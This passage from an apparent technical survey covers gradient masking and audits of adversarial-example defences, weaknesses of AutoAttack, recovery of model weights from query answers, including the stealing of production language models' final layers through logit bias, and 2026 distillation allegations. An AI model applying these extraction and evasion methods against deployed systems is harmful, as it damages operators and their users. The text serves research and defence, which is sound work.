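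The checks probably miss the noise because it only weakens the gradient. The ten-step attack still beat the one-step attack on the noisy network, as it should, and comparing the two gives no sign that both were weaker than they could have been. Popovic and colleagues relied on the 2019 paper for the full set of checks and did not report repeating them on their own networks. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but caution that it may not catch every case.

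### Measuring masking by degree

The checklist also doesn't measure how badly a network's gradients are masked. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for a measure of this. One of the two most successful candidates was the cosine between the changes that a one-step attack and a many-step attack make to an input, which the study of ensemble adversarial training had already reported for a few networks. The other was the cosine between successive steps of a many-step attack, which is low if the attack keeps changing direction.

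Gomes computed these for 25 networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows five of them, with accuracy under attacks limited to 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack is the best available estimate of each network's true robustness.

| Network | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cosine of one-step and many-step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step adversarial training | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
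| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| One-step adversarial training with a large step (16/255) | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| No defence | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

Among the defended networks, a lower cosine goes with a larger gap between the two accuracies. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, both published defences, fall in the middle. They mask part of their weakness but also have some real strength. The one-step network, an extreme case, classified 71% of ordinary images correctly but 88.5% of images altered by a one-step attack at 16/255, so the attack raised its accuracy.

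The undefended network also has a very low cosine, although nobody designed or trained it to mask anything. A low cosine therefore shows only that a one-step attack is a poor measure of the network's robustness. Showing that a test has overestimated robustness requires comparing different attacks. Gomes adds that the normal value depends on the architecture, so each architecture needs a robust network as a benchmark. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests that it used only about 200 test images.

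### Putting a lower limit on obscurity

A defence can also make a test understate a model's risk without masking the gradient. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* defines obscurity as the gap between a model's true worst-case risk and the risk an attack measures, which can arise with or without a masked gradient.

The true risk of a large network usually can't be computed, because it depends on the worst of all the permitted changes to each image. But when an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, it proves that one exists, so the true risk is at least the attack's success rate. The obscurity is therefore at least that rate minus the risk measured in the original test.

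Uesato and colleagues, who proposed this definition of obscurity, applied it to PixelDefend. The defence kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their version of its original test, but only 10% when they attacked it by estimating gradients from its outputs. PixelDefend's obscurity to the original test was therefore at least 65 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 9% by a different method.

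Uesato and colleagues also tested a denoiser, a network that cleans up each image before the classifier sees it. It had won a 2017 competition, holding up well against more than 100 attacks, and it kept 75% accuracy on adversarial ImageNet images made to fool the classifier alone. But its gradient was usable, so with access to the weights they treated the denoiser and classifier as one network, followed the gradient, and reduced accuracy to 0%. The denoiser had held up in the competition because the attackers did not know what the defence was.

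Adversarial training again held up better. It kept 47% accuracy against a gradient attack and 51% against the attack based on outputs. The output-based attack succeeded and the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images, which is some evidence that the gradient attack was finding most of the adversarial examples that existed.

Surviving an attack does not prove that a defence is secure, because an attack that nobody has tried might still succeed. An attack that fails on every image shows only that the risk is at least zero, which was known before the test. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but showing that no attack can succeed takes a mathematical proof. Without such a proof, Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a test would have found adversarial examples if they existed. A test that uses only examples made on a different model will often fail that standard.

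### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences published at three leading conferences. Almost all had withstood adaptive attacks by their inventors, but the new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every one and left most no better than an undefended model.

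One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked its gradient on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the output jumps and the gradient is useful only over a very small distance. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. They had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transferred examples, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. This smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy dropped to 0.16%.

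Other defences masked their gradients by accident. One ended by computing log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic. In a computer's rounded arithmetic, however, this step makes the gradient unstable, and removing it broke the defence. Another used so much randomness that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until it made a mistake.

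Several of the original adaptive attacks optimised the wrong objective. One defence added noise to each image and rejected those whose scores changed too much. Its inventors reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks either stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer, or continue until the network's confidence is unusually high. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise. The defence detected none of the resulting examples.

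Two versions of asymmetrical adversarial training kept some accuracy under attack, falling from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. The researchers thought a much better attack was unlikely. The inventors of 12 of the 13 defences replied to the researchers and confirmed that the attacks worked.

Many of the failed tests had reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so withstanding old attacks is only a basic check. They concluded that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence.

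### Standard attack suites and their blind spots

Designing an attack by hand is slow, so many researchers rely on AutoAttack. It combines two versions of a many-step gradient attack, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square, the random search that needs no gradient. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic checks that each attack has run long enough. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack has been tested on more than 50 models and is the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard.

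A fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack makes results comparable and catches many careless mistakes. But AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences in the 2020 audit, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attack succeeded completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found a larger weakness in AutoAttack. The defence they examined gives each class a second, "dummy" output. In a digit classifier, both "3" and "dummy 3" would count as the answer 3, and training steers adversarial versions of a 3 towards the dummy. AutoAttack tries to raise any other output above "3", but the easiest one to raise is "dummy 3", which still counts as the right answer.

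Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both outputs together. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the defence's accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under their attack. (A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42%.) About half of the defence's apparent strength existed only because AutoAttack did not find its weaknesses.

After the failures of 2020, results from general attacks are only weak evidence of robustness, though papers often rely on them. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results, because AutoAttack includes Square, which uses no gradients. That is a fair point about masking, but an attack without gradients can still optimise the wrong objective. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive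 Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) goes further and takes similar results across several kinds of attack as a sign of "genuine robustness". The most successful attack in that comparison combined a stand-in for the backward pass with averaging, both general techniques from 2018.

Even a well-chosen attack may have faulty code or too little computing time. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many robustness tests use unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. It introduces AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions.

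### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits have found masked gradients, sometimes in models with no deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. After ordinary training, the networks were often so confident that their probabilities rounded to exactly 0 and 1, much as in a distilled network. A modified loss made the attack work again. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under some training settings. It also describes tests in which the software computed the gradient incorrectly for defences that clean images with a diffusion model.

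Some defences hold up when re-tested. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and then reconstruct an image to try to remove the attacker's changes. One of them, Hyperprior, masked its gradient. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under attacks designed to bypass masking. With changes of up to 16/255, however, attacks that used an approximation in the backward pass sometimes worked better than those that used the true gradient, which suggests that some masking appears when the changes are large.

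Privacy research has the same problem. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct training images from a model, and defences against them also alter the gradients the attacker follows. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers kept testing these defences with fixed attacks and settings, so some of the reported privacy may exist only because nobody had adapted the attacks to the defences. Nasr and colleagues (2025) likewise reported that adaptive attacks got past language-model defences that had looked strong in their original tests.

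New defences are still designed to mislead the attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) alters a model's answers so that gradients estimated from queries point in a consistently wrong direction. Averaging removes random errors but not a constant bias, so there is more reason to expect this defence to survive averaging than there was for Parametric Noise Injection. The paper reports that the defence withstood averaging and an attack that tries to learn its pattern. Those are sensible tests, but the 13 defences broken in 2020 are a reason to wait for attacks designed by someone else.

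### Which defences get audited

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences have failed under later analysis. This count cannot be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail, because auditors do not choose defences at random. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that each illustrated a different idea, although they reported every one they picked. The 2018 audit covered nine defences from one conference in one year, and seven failed. Even if those nine had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

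Published audits are also a biased sample. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published audits tend to report a new kind of failure that affects many defences. An audit that failed to break a defence would probably be even harder to publish.

Many defences never get an independent test. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 1,652 that seemed to propose defences against adversarial examples. They narrowed these to 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another, but could get only 46 running after a few hours' work on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, which make a defence hard for outsiders to check but don't show that it is bad.

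Carlini and colleagues used the working defences to test whether language-model agents could audit them. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on real defences broke 21%. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. If agents become good at this, operators could have their defences audited much more cheaply, but attackers could use the same agents to break them.

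## Recovering a model's exact weights from its answers

The attackers in the audits of published defences had the weights of the models they broke. An operator can withhold the weights, but for some kinds of model an attacker can calculate them to many decimal places from the model's answers, whereas a surrogate trained on those answers only imitates the model's behaviour. With the weights, the attacker can run any white-box attack without sending another query.

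### Three queries for three unknowns

A logistic regression that returns probabilities is the easiest model to recover. As with the 3-versus-7 classifier, computing ln(p/(1 − p)) for each answer gives one linear equation in the weights and the constant b. Tramèr and colleagues note that for a model with d inputs, d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, provided no equation follows from the others. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch.

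Suppose a fraud filter has two inputs and the hidden values w₁ = 2, w₂ = −3 and b = 1. Three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.00 | b = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9526 | 3.00 | w₁ = 3 − 1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1192 | −2.00 | w₂ = −2 − 1 = −3 |

Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places barely helps the operator here. The attacker would get b = 0.99, w₁ = 1.95 and w₂ = −2.99, which puts the boundary between the classes in almost the same place. Rounding causes larger errors when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, but the attacker can choose inputs that avoid those extremes.

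If the service returns only hard labels, the attacker can search along lines for points where the label changes. At those points w·x + b is zero, so enough of them determine the weights up to a common scale. Lowd and Meek devised this method. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, it took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as solving the equations from probabilities.

### Tests on hosted services

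Tramèr and colleagues used the probabilities returned by two-class logistic regressions to recover the models, which were trained on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same class as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. Each attack would have cost less than ten cents at Google's 2016 prices.

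They then attacked models in their own accounts at two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. In each case in the table, the copy agreed with the original on every input tested.

| Service and model | Task | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Reading small images of digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Predicting income from census data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
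| BigML, decision tree | Rating credit applicants | 1,150 | 631 seconds |

The digit model had 64 inputs and ten classes, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and the attack used one query for each unknown. The income model was harder because Amazon first sorted each numerical input into ranges and did not disclose the boundaries between them. The researchers found the boundaries by changing one input at a time until the probability jumped. The boundaries also leaked some information about the training data, since Amazon had chosen them so that each range held an equal share of it.

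A decision tree doesn't give the attacker equations to solve. But BigML returned a confidence score with each answer, and the score usually differed between the tree's endpoints, so the researchers could tell which endpoint an input had reached. By changing one feature of the input until the score changed, they could find the threshold the tree applied to that feature.

Small neural networks gave less exact results. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns, the researchers collected 11,125 answers and used gradient descent to look for weights that would reproduce them. The resulting network agreed with the target on 99.99% of random inputs. But gradient descent can find weights that fit the answers almost perfectly and still differ from the target's, so this is closer to copying the target's behavior very well than to recovering its weights.

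A near-exact copy can expose training data as well as help attackers evade the original model. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model using 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training set. They estimated that reconstructing the faces by querying the original model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

### Networks that are linear in pieces

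A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where a unit switches between zero and positive output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, uses these switching points to recover the weights exactly.

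Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 5 · max(0, x₁ + 3x₂)

At the point (1, 1), the first unit's total is zero, so the unit is about to switch. The second unit's total is 4. The attacker measures the slope on both sides of this point by changing each input slightly and comparing the answers.

| | Slope along x₁ | Slope along x₂ |
|---|---|---|
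| First unit on | 11 | 12 |
| First unit off | 5 | 15 |
| Difference | 6 | −3 |

The second unit adds 5 and 15 to the slopes on both sides, so it cancels out of the difference. The difference is therefore the first unit's weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by the 3 that connects it to the output. The attacker can't separate the 3 from the weights but doesn't need to, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's answers unchanged. The first unit's total is zero at (1, 1), so its constant b satisfies 2 − 1 + b = 0, which gives b = −1.

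The sign is harder to find because the attacker does not know which side is the "on" side. Subtracting in the other order gives −6 and 3. Those weights describe a unit that switches at the same places but is on wherever the real one is off, so a copy that used them would give wrong answers.

To find switching points, the attacker picks a random line through the space of inputs and compares the output's slope at its two ends. If the slopes differ, at least one unit switches in between, and the attacker repeatedly halves the interval to locate it. The paper describes a faster search, which extends the two straight pieces of the output until they meet. If the network's real output at the meeting point matches the predicted value, the attacker has almost certainly found a single switching point.

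### From one layer to several

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the rest of the network as a smaller one. They then recover the second in the same way and continue through the last layer.

The attacker cannot tell from a switching point alone which layer its unit belongs to, so they run the first-layer calculation at every switching point they find. Points from the same first-layer unit give the same weights up to scale. Results from deeper layers don't match one another, so the attacker sets those points aside for later.

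In deeper layers, on average about half of the units feeding into a layer output zero at any given input, and the attacker can't measure the weights attached to those units there, so they have to combine partial results from several switching points. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10^−6 in the first layer became 10^−4 in the second, enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov dealt with this by computing where each partly recovered unit should switch, searching nearby for the real switching point, and correcting the weights.

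The table gives four of their results. A network labelled 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and one output.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest error in any weight or constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 × 10^−10 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10^−9 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 × 10^−9 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1 × 10^−12 |

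The 2020 attack on the 784-128-1 network, trained on MNIST digits, took less than an hour and produced a copy whose output never differed from the target's by more than 4 × 10^−8. An earlier attack on a network of the same size had used 1.2 million queries, but its largest weight error was about 0.29. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per weight, so the number of queries was not the main obstacle for networks of this size.

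Its assumptions are much more restrictive than those for linear models. The attacker has to know the architecture and be able to send any list of numbers as an input. The target has to use 64-bit arithmetic and return its raw, unrounded output. Rounding to two decimals hardly affected the three-query attack, but it would defeat this one because a tiny change to the input usually wouldn't change the rounded answer.

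### Finding the signs in polynomial time

For a network with one hidden layer no wider than its input, the attacker can find the signs by raising and lowering one unit's total while keeping the others fixed. The output changes only when the unit is on. In networks whose layers get wider, the attacker can't control the units individually, so the 2020 method required trying every combination of signs in a layer, which doubles the work with each extra unit. A layer of 256 units has 2^256 combinations, a number with 78 digits.

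An attack is polynomial-time if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented a polynomial-time way to recover the signs. As Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues explain in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), a unit passes on changes in the input only while it is on. The network's output therefore tends to change faster on the side of a switching point where the unit is on. Comparing the two sides once can mislead, but the attacker can repeat the comparison at many of the unit's switching points and take a majority vote.

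Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million weights. They relied on the 2020 method to recover the weights up to scale and sign, so their result mainly shows that finding the signs is no longer the limiting step. Foerster and colleagues later combined both steps in a complete attack, but only on networks with at most 100 hidden units in two layers.

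### Recovering weights from hard labels

These attacks compare slopes, which a service that returns only hard labels doesn't reveal. Within the region that the target labels "dog", every answer is "dog", whether or not a hidden unit has switched. The first cryptanalytic attack on ReLU networks to work from hard labels, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, took exponential time and worked on at most four hidden units.

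Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found the missing information in the shape of the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary is made of flat pieces and bends only where a unit switches on or off. An attacker who sees only labels can follow the boundary by taking small steps and searching for where the label changes.

With three inputs, the boundary resembles a folded sheet of paper. Each fold is a line in the plane on which some hidden unit switches. Two different lines in a plane determine it, but one does not, because the plane could be tilted around that line. The attacker therefore needs at least two folds from the same first-layer unit, and their shared plane gives the unit's weights up to scale and sign. Deeper layers need more folds per unit because some of each unit's inputs are zero.

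To find a unit's sign, the attacker starts at the fold that unit causes in the boundary, walks along the boundary in both directions, and measures the distance to the next fold caused by a later layer. Later units tend to switch sooner on the side where the first unit is active. The measured difference in speed between the two sides was typically about 20%. If each walk indicates the correct side 55% of the time, about 1,000 walks give 99% confidence.

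A test of the method used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 weights and constants and 832 hidden units in four layers. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, usually to at least 18 bits of precision, or about five decimal digits. Recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours, and every sign was correct.

These times understate how long a real attack would take, because the researchers took several shortcuts. They calculated the boundary's direction from the network's own formula instead of finding it with queries, and assumed the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They also left out the time for grouping folds by unit, a step they said would take weeks if done naively. They describe their tests as a proof of concept and leave a complete black-box attack to future work.

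The paper doesn't give a total number of queries, but its description of the method allows a rough estimate. Finding the boundary's direction on one side of a fold takes a search in each of 3,071 directions. If each search takes 20 queries, the two sides together take about 123,000. Later layers can require millions of folds, and a million would take over 100 billion queries, or nearly four years at 1,000 queries a second. More efficient searches could reduce this considerably, but a polynomial attack can still require a very large number of queries.

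### Units that almost never switch

A hidden unit that never switches on or off leaves no fold for the attacker to find. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that such units undermine the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. They call a unit "dead" if it is almost always off and "persistent" if it is almost always on. Dead units barely hinder the attack because they contribute nothing to later layers, but persistent units affect all later layers.

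The researchers trained 20-layer networks, with 256 units in each hidden layer, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each unit was on. In each layer, they looked for the units that switched between on and off least often. The probability that these units switched fell exponentially with depth.

They then collected a million folds and found that a unit's share of them was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the unit is on. This is the chance that two random inputs leave the unit in different states. It is 0.5 for a unit that is on half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is off for a single input in a million, so an attacker would expect to find the second unit's folds 250,000 times less often.

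The attacker also cannot simply skip such a unit. Ito and colleagues left one persistent unit in the ninth layer unrecovered and tried to recover the tenth layer without it. Collecting more folds reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the target's width. Ito and colleagues argue that attackers who see the raw outputs face the same problem, because a unit that never switches does not change the slope either.

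Ito and colleagues' remedy, which they call cross-layer extraction, relies on the fact that a persistent unit, one that is always on, never applies its cut-off at zero. For example, if a unit computes max(0, x + 100) and x always lies between 0 and 1, its output is always x + 100, so the next layer receives a linear function of x. The positions of the next layer's folds depend on the persistent units' weights as well as that layer's own, so the attacker can learn about the persistent units from those folds.

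The attack recovers the weights of a single persistent unit up to a scale factor, but when there are several such units, it recovers only combinations of their weights. In tests on MNIST networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent units in the fourth layer, the recovered combinations matched the true ones almost exactly. The copied model then omits the cut-off for those units.

The copy is guaranteed to be accurate only while those units stay in their usual state. If it contains ten persistent and ten dead units, and each changes state for at most one random input in a million, the copy is correct for at least 99.998% of random inputs. That would be enough for most attackers who want to build adversarial examples, although it does not mean they have fully recovered the weights.

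The two groups' claims conflict less than the titles suggest. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had warned that their attack could fail in unusual cases and found units that rarely switched on in their own four-layer network. Their argument for polynomial time holds if every unit that matters switches reasonably often, and Ito and colleagues showed that this condition becomes less realistic as networks get deeper. Their evidence comes from plain 20-layer networks, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in other designs.

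Both attacks also remain largely theoretical. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker can locate folds without error, and they say it is unclear whether the methods work once rounding errors build up over many layers. The same three researchers reported complete hard-label recovery in 2026, but on networks only 16 units wide.

### The final layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of much larger commercial models. This layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. It multiplies the list by a matrix with one row per token and h columns.

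The vocabulary is usually much larger than h, which limits the scores the model can produce. If h is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, for example, every list of four scores is a combination of the same two columns of the matrix, whatever the prompt. Once the attacker has seen two independent lists, every further list is a combination of those two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists for more than h prompts and uses singular value decomposition to count how many are independent. This count equals h, and the same calculation gives the matrix up to an unknown h × h transformation.

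The services returned log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token to make it more likely. The researchers used this bias to bring other tokens into the returned list a few at a time, read their log probabilities and subtracted the effect of the bias.

For under $20, the researchers recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack was cheap because customers could use logit bias and log probabilities together, so blocking that combination makes it more expensive. The researchers also described slower versions that need no log probabilities.

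Ada has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its final layer holds about 51 million numbers. The attack works on a layer this large because the layer is linear and comes last, so the model's scores expose it directly. Unlike the attacks on ReLU networks, this one can't continue to the layer before, because the unknown transformation hides the model's internal numbers and the earlier layers are not linear.

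### How far this is from a large model's full weights

The CIFAR-10 network of 2024 had under a million weights and constants, and recovering them depended on shortcuts unavailable to outsiders. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion, about 187,000 times as many.

Large models are hard to copy exactly for reasons besides their size. In the attacks on ReLU networks, the attacker must be able to change inputs by tiny amounts, but a language model accepts only whole tokens, and an ordinary image file allows just 256 brightness levels. Large models also commonly run at 16-bit precision or lower, while the attacks assume something close to 64-bit. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote in 2020 that replacing ReLUs with units that aren't piecewise linear would prevent their attack, and many language models now use smooth units.

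The architecture may be secret too, but the attacks on ReLU networks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units. The hard-label versions also assume that every layer is fully connected, though in principle they could handle a convolutional layer, which can be written as a fully connected one with many repeated and zero weights. For simpler models, Tramèr and colleagues suggest guessing several model types, fitting each to the same set of answers, and keeping the one that fits best. This worked on Amazon's service, where documentation narrowed the possibilities, but a large network has many more possible designs to test.

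These methods are therefore unlikely to recover a large language model's full weights from its answers. But they can recover a logistic regression or a small decision tree if its operator returns confidence scores.

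## Distillation of deployed language models, and tests of defences against it

A developer can distil a rival language model's abilities into its own model by training on the rival model's answers, without seeing the rival model's weights. US companies and government agencies say that several Chinese developers have done this on a large scale, and researchers have begun to test defences that providers could use.

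### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the copying broke its terms of service.

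| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

A developer can train a model to imitate Claude's replies, or can have Claude grade the model's own attempts at a task and use the grades as rewards in further training. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's prompts included such grading tasks.

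Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from account and network data, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

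OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memorandum to the US House select committee on China. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

In September three US agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

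Chinese officials have defended the practice. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times in November 2026, describes a July meeting at which US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. According to a US official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

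Anthropic also accepts that distillation is a legitimate and common way to train a model. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

### How much did the copying contribute?

To show that distillation was the core of a company's strategy, the agencies would need evidence that the copied answers made its models much better. The public evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that companies collected answers.

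Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But they date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, although August is also late to be called "mid-2025". DeepSeek may still have collected data from the other models, but the mistake is a good reason to want the records behind the list.

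The number of exchanges does not settle the question either. DeepSeek accounts for under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. Developers now train large models on trillions of tokens, so even a few billion copied tokens would be a tiny share of the total. But the last stages of training need far less text, and a small number of good examples can matter there. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters story, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about 14 times that number.

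The same researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and supports US export controls on chips. In its post, it argues that people wrongly take the laboratories' rapid progress as a sign that the controls do not work. If that progress depends heavily on copying, the case for the controls looks stronger. Anthropic's claim may still be true, despite its interest in the matter.

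Reuters had better evidence that the practice exists, because much of it came from people who had used distillation themselves. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation of American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that companies were writing software to automate it.

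Together, these reports leave little doubt that developers have trained models on the outputs of closed models whose weights they never saw. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of any Chinese model's ability came from this training.

### Does a copied language model help an attacker?

The allegations concern skills such as coding and reasoning, and include no evidence about attacks developed on a copy and then used against the original. A capable copy is not necessarily a good surrogate for developing such attacks. Shi and colleagues' attacker used far more queries to fool an image classifier than to imitate it.

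A copy can solve the same problems as the original and still behave quite differently. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, measured both accuracy and resemblance to the target for six ways of copying a language model. The target had 70 billion weights, the copy started as an 8-billion-weight model from the same family, and each method was limited to 1,000 queries. They measured accuracy on six sets of test questions, and resemblance by comparing the copy's replies to open-ended prompts with the target's. A resemblance score of 1 is a perfect match, and two unrelated texts would score about 0.

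The Model Leeching method trains its copy only on the answer part of each reply. The copy averaged 61.05% on the test questions but scored 0.073 for resemblance. QEDKS trains on complete replies and asks follow-up questions about them. Its copy was slightly less accurate, at 59.10%, but scored 0.349 for resemblance. An attacker looking for the target's weaknesses might prefer the QEDKS copy, but this is a guess because the researchers did not build attacks on either.

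Two other studies of defences, *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), also measured only what the copy could do. A direct test of whether copying helps an attacker would build the same attacks on several copies, each trained with a different number of queries, and count how many succeed against the original. It would also need an equally capable surrogate that had never seen the original's outputs, to show whether copying had helped or whether any good language model would have done as well.

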